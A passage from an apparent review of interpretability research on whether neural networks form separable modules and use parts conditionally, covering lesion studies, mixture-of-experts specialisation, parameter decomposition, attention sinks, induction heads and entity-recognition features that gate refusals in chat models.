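An example with two neurons shows the difference. Let a be a quantity that only task A needs, and b a quantity that only task B needs. If the neurons hold a and b, deleting either one damages only one task. If they hold a + b and a − b, deleting either one damages both tasks, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts a on one axis and b on the other. If they hold a + b and b, no rotation separates the two quantities completely, but a linear map does, because subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's gives a.

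To remove a subspace, Saha and colleagues transformed the activity at every time step, set the subspace's coordinates to zero, transformed the result back and let the network continue. They scored the damage with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if that difference is negative.

In a second experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. The intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion, about chance, but only to 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced accuracy to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops were 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects were 3.6 and 2.6 points, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

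| Network and tasks | By neuron | After rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus: opposite direction or stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh: the same two tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh: motion or colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

The softplus networks have separate parts at all three levels, whereas the tanh networks separate only by subspace. Weight clustering would probably miss these subspaces, because it groups whole neurons and each neuron in the tanh networks contributes to both functions.

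The motion and colour networks also had directions that Saha and colleagues assigned to neither function. Removing these directions reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%. So these networks contain two separable parts and a third part that both tasks need.

Researchers could read information from the same networks that the networks didn't depend on. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts a variable. For motion, that direction accounted for 77% of the variation between trials, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing 15 dimensions chosen by the new method cut accuracy on motion by about 39 points.

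### Whether the search creates the separation

Saha and colleagues trained a linear map to find a sufficient subspace for each task. A linear map with thousands of adjustable numbers might be able to separate almost anything, which could produce a high selectivity score. Every 100 training epochs, they also estimated how selective the resulting damage would be, and they kept the map with the best estimate, which also favours a high score.

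In ten motion and colour networks, the maps that Saha and colleagues trained averaged an index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by exactly the same amounts. When they shuffled the correct answers and retrained the maps, the average was 0.010. Neither a map's flexibility nor training on shuffled answers is therefore enough to produce a double dissociation.

Pairs of overlapping real tasks are a harder test, because the search has something to find in both tasks. In one pair, the network reports the stronger of two stimuli, either with or without a delay between them, so the tasks overlap almost completely. Even with the most favourable settings, this pair scored at most 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. Another pair, which shared a comparison step but differed in which stimuli to ignore, scored no higher. These low scores are good evidence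 that the method tracks how much two tasks overlap.

The controls don't establish what the separate subspaces do. Motion and colour evidence enter the network through separate inputs. If one subspace carried the motion evidence, removing it would ruin decisions about motion even if a single shared mechanism made both kinds of decision. Removing the remainder damaged both tasks, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. Setting coordinates to zero may also put the network in states that never occur in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing, although the small side effects suggest that this wasn't severe.

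The evidence from larger models is weaker because it comes from retrieval. Saha and colleagues repainted each photo in a set in many artistic styles. They trained one subspace to place images with the same content close together, and another to do the same for style. With Swin-Base, an image transformer, they found the 99 nearest neighbours of each test image in each subspace. Neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When they could only assign whole neurons to one subspace or the other, both ratios were close to 1, and a ratio of 1 means no separation.

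The result held for several families of image model but not for ResNets, a widely used design in which style separated only weakly under every type of map. With random labels, the ratios returned to about 1. As expected, the method also did not separate an image's content from its category, because the digit an image shows determines its category.

For language models, the subspaces were for syntax and meaning. The tests checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases or sentences with the same grammar and different words. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, assigning whole neurons to subspaces barely separated syntax from meaning, while a rotation or a linear map separated them strongly. Saha and colleagues caution that the result for meaning is partly unsurprising, because paraphrases often share words.

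The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but its discussion lists the ablation experiment as a next step. That experiment would remove the content subspace and test whether the model stops recognising objects but still judges textures correctly.

### Training pressures that produce modules

Researchers have looked for the conditions that determine whether a training run produces modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested noise as one such condition. Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs. Each output was a different random function of one input, so the network could solve the task with four separate channels. It could also mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, which can be done in far more ways.

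During training, they added noise to each neuron with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. With α = 0, which makes the noise equally strong at every neuron, the trained networks mixed their channels. With α = 1, which resembles the variability of real neurons, or α = 2, the networks developed four separate channels.

The mathematics of one hidden layer helps to explain this. The noise adds an expected amount to the squared error:

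extra loss = σ² × Σ w² |h|^α

The sum runs over the hidden neurons' outgoing weights w, and σ sets the strength of the noise. When α = 0, the penalty no longer depends on the activity and becomes a penalty on squared weights, equivalent to weight decay. Rotating the hidden activity so that it mixes the channels leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so this penalty does not discourage mixing.

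Suppose two hidden neurons both carry a value of 5 from an irrelevant input, and the output cancels them with weights of +1 and −1. Let σ be 0.1. Equal noise adds 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 to the squared error, the same amount as if both neurons had a value of 0. With α = 2, each neuron's noise has a variance of 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, so cancelling the irrelevant signal adds 0.5 to the squared error. The network can avoid this added error by keeping irrelevant signals out of the channel.

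Qian and colleagues also added a version of this extra loss directly to the training formula, without any noise, and again got separate channels. The effect was weaker with tanh or sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off, and multiplicative noise produced no modules in a purely linear network. Stronger noise made the channels clearer but the predictions worse, and the amount of data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

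These modules were partly designed in, because Qian and colleagues chose a task that splits perfectly into four and added the noise in the hope of getting modules. But engineers already use a similar kind of noise, dropout, to prevent overfitting. Dropout replaces a neuron's activity h with zero at random, so the size of the disturbance grows with h², as it does with the added noise when α = 2. Dropout also produced separate channels in Qian and colleagues' network, which may explain why it made the clusters clearer in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. When an engineer adds dropout only to prevent overfitting, any modules that result are emergent.

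Separate parts can also form without noise that grows with activity. Saha and colleagues trained softplus networks with equal noise at every neuron, and most of the neurons still specialised. Those networks performed one task at a time, whereas the four-channel network had to compute all its functions on every input, so its channels, though separable, are never idle.

Penalising connections has a similar effect to activity-dependent noise. Shi and colleagues compared penalties on the absolute size of the weights, which drive many to exactly zero, with a penalty on their squares, which mostly shrinks them. Their modularity score measures how much each important weight's influence is concentrated on one of the five calculations. Without a penalty, the median score in the last of the three hidden layers was 0.28 at the end of training. With a fairly strong penalty on absolute size, it rose from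 0.52 early in training to 0.88. The first layer stayed weakly specialised, perhaps because all five calculations use the same two numbers and can share the early processing.

The squared penalty, which amounts to weight decay, left larger subnetworks that preserved their calculations less well. Weight decay produced no separate channels in Qian and colleagues' network either. Engineers ordinarily use weight decay, so the usual way of training may not put much pressure on networks to form modules. Shi and colleagues added the absolute penalty to study its effect on organisation, but they didn't specify where modules should form. The location and function of their modules were therefore more emergent than the fact that modules formed at all.

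Scarce resources can also encourage modules to specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two modules and varied the number of connections between them. Only extreme separation guaranteed that each module would take on its own function. Specialisation was more likely when resources were scarce, and it required inputs with features that could be meaningfully separated. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* likewise treats specialisation as not guaranteed by a modular architecture, and studies mathematically when linear modules achieve it.

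Béna and Goodman's network has modules by design, and training determines only how they divide the work. Their result is still a reason for caution about networks in which clusters emerge. Golechha and colleagues could separate the clusters almost completely without getting any extra specialisation, which is what we would expect if training puts little pressure on a network with enough capacity to give each part a different job.

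## Language models: how much of the network each token uses

A language model handles far more kinds of input than the networks in those lesion experiments, so more of it could be idle on any given input. Processing a word in a recipe, for instance, shouldn't require what the model has learned about closing brackets in computer code. Researchers have looked for idle parts by grouping feed-forward neurons, replacing layers with sparser ones, and splitting a model's weights into thousands of removable pieces.

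### Groups of feed-forward neurons

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

output = Σ ReLU(rᵢ · x) × wᵢ

Here x is the token's current vector, rᵢ is the vector of neuron i's input weights, and wᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron adds nothing when rᵢ · x is negative. A layer has activation sparsity if most of its neurons output zero on a typical token. If 150 of 3,072 neurons are active on a token, a researcher could delete the other 2,922 for that token without changing the layer's output.

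A network can have sparse activations without having modules, because each token could activate a different scattered set of neurons. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the neurons of T5, a Google language model, form groups with distinct functions. They used correlations between neurons to divide each layer into groups, which they called experts, after the mixture-of-experts architecture. This only labeled the neurons, since T5's weights stayed the same and the model still ran every neuron.

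They scored each neuron on 576 yes-or-no classifications. Of these, 529 separated two senses of a word, 39 separated true facts from altered ones, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. A neuron's score measured how well its highest activation in a text predicted the answer. An expert counted as functional if it held significantly more of the top-scoring 1% of neurons than expected by chance.

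Zhang and colleagues found that 12.0% of T5's experts were functional for the standard tasks, compared with 0.7% when they assigned neurons to groups at random. The figures were 21.4% and 6.1% for facts, and 33.8% and 25.2% for word senses, where the grouping added much less.

They then added random noise to the experts with the highest task scores in the last four layers. Perturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, about 3% of all the experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left T5 performing close to chance. When the perturbed share was above 6%, perturbing whole experts did more damage than perturbing the same number of neurons chosen individually for their high scores. The neurons in an expert therefore seem to depend on one another.

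This is good evidence that the experts matter, but weak evidence that each has its own function. Zhang and colleagues ranked the experts by their combined score on four tasks, and the noise also damaged five tasks that were not used in the ranking. A double dissociation would need noise that damages one task but spares another. Random noise can also do harm by spoofing, that is, by giving later layers values they never received in training.

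The effect was much smaller in Switch Transformer, a relative of T5 with built-in experts, where Zhang and colleagues blocked experts instead of adding noise. The full model averaged 73.23 on seven tasks. It averaged 74.45 when restricted to the functional experts in its last four layers, and 72.78 when restricted to an equal number of other experts. However, they fine-tuned the model after each restriction, so the remaining experts could have learned to do what the blocked ones had done.

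The groups form early in training. Zhang and colleagues ranked the experts by score at successive points in training and compared each ranking with the next. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for single neurons. Averaging over many neurons gives a steadier score, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because random groups of neurons also settled later than the experts. They concluded that training fixes a coarse division of labour first and the roles of single neurons later. For T5, they formed the groups from the finished model, which favours neurons that ended up related.

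Nobody designed T5 to have such groups, so they are emergent. Their functions may still be narrower than a person would expect, as models with built-in experts illustrate. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture of experts with 128 experts in each expert layer and eight active per token, so about 94% are idle for any given token. The experts specialised in features such as prepositions and punctuation, so the tokens of a single maths problem together used most or all of them. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, scores on subject exams fell by about 10 percentage points, and the drop grew to about 15 points when they kept 12.5%.

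The paper's own model, EMO, had the same architecture, but during training all the tokens in a document had to use experts from a shared pool. The same cuts lowered its performance by only about 1 and 3 points, and the experts specialised in subjects such as maths and code. The training didn't specify which subjects to separate, but making the separation usable took a deliberate constraint. A network can leave most of its parts idle on every token without having a part for maths that someone could keep or remove.

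### Sparsity in the weights or in the data

In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) asked whether an ordinary feed-forward layer behaves like a mixture of experts. He trained new layers, called students, to reproduce the output of the middle layer in each of three small language models. Some students were ordinary dense layers. Others had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, with a router that ran only a few of them on each token.

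On about four million vectors that the models produced while processing Wikipedia articles, the sparse students were more accurate than dense students with the same number of active neurons. For two of the three models, Pythia-410M and Gemma-270M, a sparse student sometimes matched a dense one with eight times as many active neurons.

Boix-Adsera then repeated the experiment with random inputs. He drew them from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same mean, spread and correlations between pairs of coordinates as the real vectors. The sparse students now had no significant advantage. The layer's weights were identical in both experiments, so the weights alone can't explain why a sparse student works.

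A layer that copies a list of d numbers illustrates the mathematics behind this. If every input has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, a mixture of d one-neuron experts can copy any input with one expert active, whereas a dense layer must run at least d neurons. Gaussian inputs are harder to copy because they have components in every direction. Boix-Adsera proved that no mixture with fewer than d/2 active neurons can copy Gaussian inputs accurately, unless the number of possible combinations of experts grows exponentially with d.

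A layer that copies its input treats every direction alike, so its weights contain no modules. A sparse student can still replace it if the inputs are sparse. The success of Boix-Adsera's students is therefore at least as much evidence about the vectors that reach a layer as about the layer itself. Those vectors also depend partly on training, because earlier layers compute them from the text with trained weights. How much of a model is used at once depends on both its weights and its inputs, and it could be far more on inputs unlike the training data.

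The students also had new weights, so they show only that a sparse layer could replace the original layer, not that the original's neurons already divide the computation this way.

The best students combined the router's experts with a set of neurons that always ran. With 256 active neurons in total, a student of Pythia-70M left 2.3% of the variance unexplained when half of those neurons were always on, and 3.0% when the router chose all of them. The always-on neurons somewhat resemble a default that the experts supplement, although the router uses the layer's input to choose experts before the always-on neurons have produced any output. Boix-Adsera thinks the arrangement helps mainly because it is easier to train.

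### Cutting the weights into removable pieces

Adversarial parameter decomposition learns to split each of a model's original weight matrices into pieces so that each token needs as few pieces as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to the 67-million-weight transformer described at the start.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix with a reading direction V and a writing direction U. It multiplies U by how far the input vector points along V. If V is (1, 0) and U is (2, 3), the input (4, 7) produces 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12), and the input (0, 7) produces (0, 0). The pieces of a matrix add up to the original matrix, apart from a leftover that the method is designed to keep small. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate circuits that overlap in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices.

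A second network then takes the model's internal activations as input and estimates each piece's causal importance, g, at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full).

The method checks these values by multiplying each piece by a number called a mask, which can lie anywhere from the piece's importance, g, to 1. A piece with an importance of 0.3 can run at any strength from 30% to 100%. The method then compares the masked model's next-token probabilities with the original's using the KL divergence, which is zero when they match. There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for the most damaging ones, called adversarial masks, using gradient ascent, which adjusts the masks step by step to increase the divergence.

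Testing many combinations helps rule out pieces that reproduce the model's outputs but have no relation to how it works. Someone could invent a separate piece for each training example that gave the right output on that example, and mark all the other pieces as unimportant for it. This lookup table would pass a test that fully removed the unimportant pieces. When the masks leave many of those pieces partly switched on, their outputs add up and make the prediction wrong.

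Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to reduce a weighted sum of five terms:

- the error under random masks;
- the error under adversarial masks;
- the total importance of all pieces, with each value raised to a power p;
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important often;
- the squared size of the leftover.

The fourth term keeps the method from merging unrelated functions into one piece. With importances of 0 or 1, a piece used on n tokens in a batch adds n × log₂(1 + n) to the term. One piece that performs two unrelated functions on 500 tokens each adds 1,000 × 9.97 = 9,970, while two pieces that perform one function each add 2 × 500 × 8.97 = 8,970, so splitting the functions lowers the total.

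#### What each token used

At the end of training, 9,972 pieces were still live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The average token used 205 of them, or 2.1%. Of those 205, 92 were in the last of the four layers and 19 were in the second.

Many pieces had narrow roles. One in the second layer's attention responded to the word "it", and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A piece in the third layer's feed-forward weights was involved in predicting emoticons, and the researchers edited it by hand so that the model would tend to follow a colon with "o". They describe this example as cherry-picked. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

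Two other pieces, which together direct attention to the previous few tokens, were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Like the layer's other query and key pieces, these two had weights spread over several attention heads, so removing one head at a time might not have revealed their function. Searching by neuron similarly failed to reveal the subspaces in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks.

The 205 pieces reproduce the model imperfectly. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on new text and the share of the original model's training compute that was enough to reach the same loss.

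| What Bushnaq and colleagues kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The stripped-down model is about as good as the original was 12% of the way through training, so some of what the model learned later must depend on pieces the method marked as unused.

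#### When the unused pieces matter

Adversarial masks caused much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, when the output was unrelated to the original. The search could weaken a piece only as far as its importance allowed, and it had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch.

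Small effects that usually cancel can produce this result. Suppose each of about 9,800 unused pieces changes one logit by 0.01, half of them raising it and half lowering it. Removing any single piece changes the logit by only 0.01, and removing a random half of them typically changes it by about 0.5. But removing all the pieces that lower the logit raises it by 49, which is enough to decide the prediction.

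The capacity argument predicts something similar, because circuits that share neurons leak signal into one another. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, since a strong enough search can exploit this noise even in circuits that a person would reasonably call inactive, and they accept that those circuits are slightly involved in the output. They also think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs, so it isn't clear how much of the breakdown comes from the model and how much from the method. So far, the finding that pieces are used conditionally holds for single pieces and random combinations, but not for the worst-case combinations.

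### Whether the method finds only what it assumes

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular and use only some of their mechanisms on any given input. Their loss also penalises importance, which favours finding sparse use. A critic could therefore say that the 2.1% figure results from the method's design.

This is partly right, because the researchers choose how heavily to penalise importance relative to error. A heavier penalty would give fewer pieces per token and a worse copy of the model. The figure of 205 depends on that choice, so it isn't simply the amount of the network that a token needs.

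But the penalty can't make a dense computation sparse without increasing the error. If every token needed most of the weights, low importance values would produce large errors whenever the masks removed pieces. The error rose by 0.13 under random masks and by 0.23 with the unused pieces removed. These increases are too large to ignore, but a model that needed all 9,972 pieces on every token would hardly do this well without 98% of them.

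Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of pieces available, from half to four times the original number. The number of live pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (under a slightly different way of counting), and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. By comparison, transcoders, which are wide replacement layers trained to imitate feed-forward layers while activating few units, used more units whenever more were available, splitting broad features into narrower ones. The number of live pieces therefore doesn't just reflect the number available, but it could still reflect the penalties, which this test wasn't designed to examine.

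Another check tested whether the texts on which a piece is important share a recognisable theme, which the loss doesn't reward. The researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importance values below 0.1, the pieces did about as well as transcoder units trained layer by layer. If the method had divided the weights into arbitrary fragments, there would be no reason for a fragment's texts to share a theme.

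A more direct test of circularity would be to decompose the same architecture with random weights, or the trained model on Gaussian inputs like those Boix-Adsera used. If we also measured 2% use there with the same loss of accuracy, the figure would be weak evidence about what training builds. On the evidence so far, the model probably uses many of its pieces conditionally, but the exact share is uncertain.

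### Neurons with one main job

Much of the interest in learned pieces came from the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Two publications from 2026 challenge that belief. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its feed-forward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few concepts. The researchers used the neurons directly to trace circuits that affect the output.

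In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B estimated that nearly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

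One of the essay's examples is a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated this as an arbitrary mix. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a V-shaped contour, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Another example, a language neuron, responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which Cammarata sees as one function that branched out during training.

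As that last example shows, the total number of clean poles depends heavily on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's standard is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed. Counting poles separately also raises the total, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

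Press reports contrasted the new figures with Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI, which explained only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi warned in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from GPT-2 XL and the second from Qwen. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that Cammarata now puts the share for GPT-2 XL at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is the standard for deciding whether a neuron has been explained.

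A narrower claim would be that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Such a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs, which is how circuits in superposition could share neurons without interfering.

If these claims hold up, separable parts would be easier to find, because a researcher could start from neurons instead of learning a new set of pieces. The claims are less direct evidence about conditional use, because knowing what makes a neuron fire doesn't establish how often it fires or whether the output would change without it. Nanda also noted that an accurate account of single neurons can miss what they do in combination, which the adversarial masks illustrate.

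### Content or failure as the trigger

None of these experiments shows that a model uses a part because a default has failed. The part that responds to "it" becomes important because the word is present, just as darkness switched on the second part of the invented cat classifier. A model made entirely of such parts would use most of them only for certain inputs and would have no fallback.

An average can also hide a fallback. A model that used 205 pieces on every token would have the same average as one that used 150 on nine tokens out of ten and 700 on the tenth. The second pattern would be worth investigating, especially if the tokens that used 700 were ones that the early layers predicted badly. But rare words and unusual formatting might also need more pieces, so even a strong correlation with difficulty would not establish what triggers the extra pieces.

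Another reason causal importance is a poor guide to backups is that it can fail to distinguish an idle backup from a component that is irrelevant to the token. Suppose a default and a backup can each produce the right answer, and the backup switches on only when the default's output is missing. While the default works, the decomposition can mark the default as essential and the backup as removable, and every permitted mask will leave the output intact. To tell a backup from an irrelevant component, a researcher has to disable the default on the same text and see whether the idle component switches on.

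## Idle attention heads and the default answer about unfamiliar names

Researchers have traced two switches in language models closely enough to study what triggers them. One keeps an attention head idle on most text and activates it when a suitable token appears. The other determines whether a chat model answers a question about a person or says that it can't. Each switch has a default state that changes when the network detects something specific in the input.

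### How an attention head does nothing

An attention head uses the softmax function to turn relevance scores into weights. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every weight is above zero and the weights add up to 1. Each token then contributes its value vector, multiplied by its weight, to the head's output.

Suppose a head can attend to three words and none is relevant, so each scores 0. Each gets a weight of 1/3, and the head adds a mixture of three irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. Lowering all three scores to −10 leaves the weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

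The head can avoid this if one token has a value vector close to zero. In many language models the first token of the text has such a vector, and heads put unneeded attention on it, which makes it an attention sink. Suppose the first token scores 5 while the three words still score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token gets 148/151, or 98%, of the weight, and the head's output shrinks to 2% of what it was. If one of the words then becomes relevant and scores 8 (e⁸ is about 2,981), that word gets 95% of the weight and the head outputs the word's value vector almost in full.

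The weight that does not go to the sink therefore acts as a gate on the head, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, pointed out. They derived a formula for it:

gate = 1 − sink weight = σ(L − s)

Here s is the sink's score, L is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over the other tokens, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. In the example with three irrelevant words, L is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and s is 5, so the gate is σ(1.1 − 5) = σ(−3.9) ≈ 0.02. The scores depend on both the current token and the earlier ones, so a change in either can open the gate.

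### A head that acts on three characters

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this behaviour in a task small enough to analyse. Their Bigram-Backcopy task uses sequences drawn from 64 characters. After 61 of them, the next character is chosen at random, according to how often each character follows the current one in a sample of Shakespeare. The other three (t, e and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "ht" continues with "h".

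One experiment used a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer. On the 61 ordinary characters, the head attended mostly to a marker at the start of the sequence, whose value vector had become very small. On the trigger characters, where the model had to copy the preceding character, the head attended to that character. Zeroing the head left the ordinary predictions unaffected but made copying worse than random guessing. Zeroing the feed-forward layer made the ordinary predictions close to random, while copying stayed well above chance.

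This is nearly a double dissociation, and the network uses the head conditionally. The current character triggers the head, and the feed-forward layer doesn't have to make a bad prediction first.

But the default's performance does matter during training. Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model whose feed-forward layer already predicts the ordinary characters correctly. Anything the head adds from earlier characters then makes the prediction worse, so gradient descent raises the start marker's attention score. Attention moves to the token with the least harmful value vector, and training shrinks that vector more as the token gets more attention, so the two changes reinforce each other.

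If that value vector is small and constant, the marker's score grows like ½ ln t, where t is training time. The leak from the other characters then falls roughly as 1/√t, so a hundred times more training cuts it about tenfold. Guo and colleagues also replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which allows every weight to be zero, and the model still learned the task without forming a sink.

Interference is therefore enough to make gradient descent leave a part idle. Training kept the head idle where the default already worked, but in the trained network the character alone determines whether the head is idle.

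### Idle heads in pretrained models

Guo and colleagues found a similar head in Meta's language model Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head raised the model's loss significantly on code and barely changed it on Wikipedia. They picked this head because its condition is easy to describe. Many other heads also switch with the context, but their conditions are harder to interpret.

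Attention to the first token is a poor way to count idle heads, though. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of spotting them in 14 models. They zeroed the heads that each method picked, choosing again for each input, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could zero just over 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they picked heads by attention to the first token, they found fewer than 5%.

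The most reliable sign that a head was idle was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. In one OLMo-2 model, this test identified 19.5% of heads as removable, compared with 1.5% for a test based on attention to the first token. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention can still matter if the other 10% goes to a token whose value vector is ten times the usual length.

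A head that is idle on one input may also be idle on all of them, in which case its use isn't conditional. Fu and colleagues compare the gated heads to the experts in a mixture of experts, with the sink doing the routing. But when they averaged each head's gate over many tokens, they found that a fixed subset of heads did most of the work. This imbalance grew during training before levelling off, and they had to add a term to the loss to spread the work more evenly. Some of the removable heads in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests may therefore do little on any input. (For models without built-in gates, Fu and colleagues' averages rest on attention to the sink, so they could also count some useful heads as idle.)

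### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text, have the clearest condition for being active. If "Pemberton" appears once and "Pem" appears again later, an induction head attends to what followed the first "Pem" and raises the probability of "berton".

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared ordinary text with random token sequences, each repeated once. On ordinary text, three of GPT-2's induction heads put 79% to 97% of their attention on the first token. On the second copy of a random sequence, induction heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the token they should copy. Li found the same switch in Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Induction heads tended to change more than other heads, but this tendency was weaker in Llama (correlation 0.18) than in GPT-2 (0.43) or Pythia (0.44).

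These experiments measured where the heads attend, not how much the output depends on them, so they are only indirect evidence of conditional use. They do help identify what triggers the heads. Grammar and general knowledge can't predict random tokens, so the model's other methods fail on both copies. If that failure alone triggered the induction heads, they would engage on the first copy too. Instead, they attended to the first token until the second copy began, so the trigger must include a match with earlier text.

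An induction head that needed both a match and a failed default prediction would behave the same way on these sequences as one that needed only a match. Telling the two apart would require repeated text that the model can already predict without the repetition, such as a famous proverb quoted twice. If the induction heads are just as active on that text, they aren't a fallback. Backup heads, which take over when other heads are removed, are a more promising candidate for a module that the network uses only when needed.

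### Features for known and unknown names

The second switch concerns what a model does with a name it has no information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

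They then used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, and looked for features that separated the two groups in all four categories. One feature responded to names like "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to names like "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers.

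Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering the chat version of the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. Without steering, the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 declined to answer some of their 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% in every category and made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

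The unknown-entity feature also affects the heads that retrieve facts. Two heads, in layers 18 and 20, move information about an entity to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the model's representation of a known name, these heads attended less to that name.

### A "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

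In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that its default was to decline to answer. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it didn't recognise the name. A group of "can't answer" features received input directly from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. Other features promoted naming a sport, but the refusal pathway outweighed them.

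When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". As an invented illustration, let the refusal signal be ReLU(4 − 6k), where k is how strongly the model recognises the name, from 0 to 1. At k = 0 the signal is 4 and the model declines to answer, while at k = 1 the signal is 0 and does not block the answer.

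The researchers tested this by changing the features' activity. Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words of doubt such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to cause a refusal, and most interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

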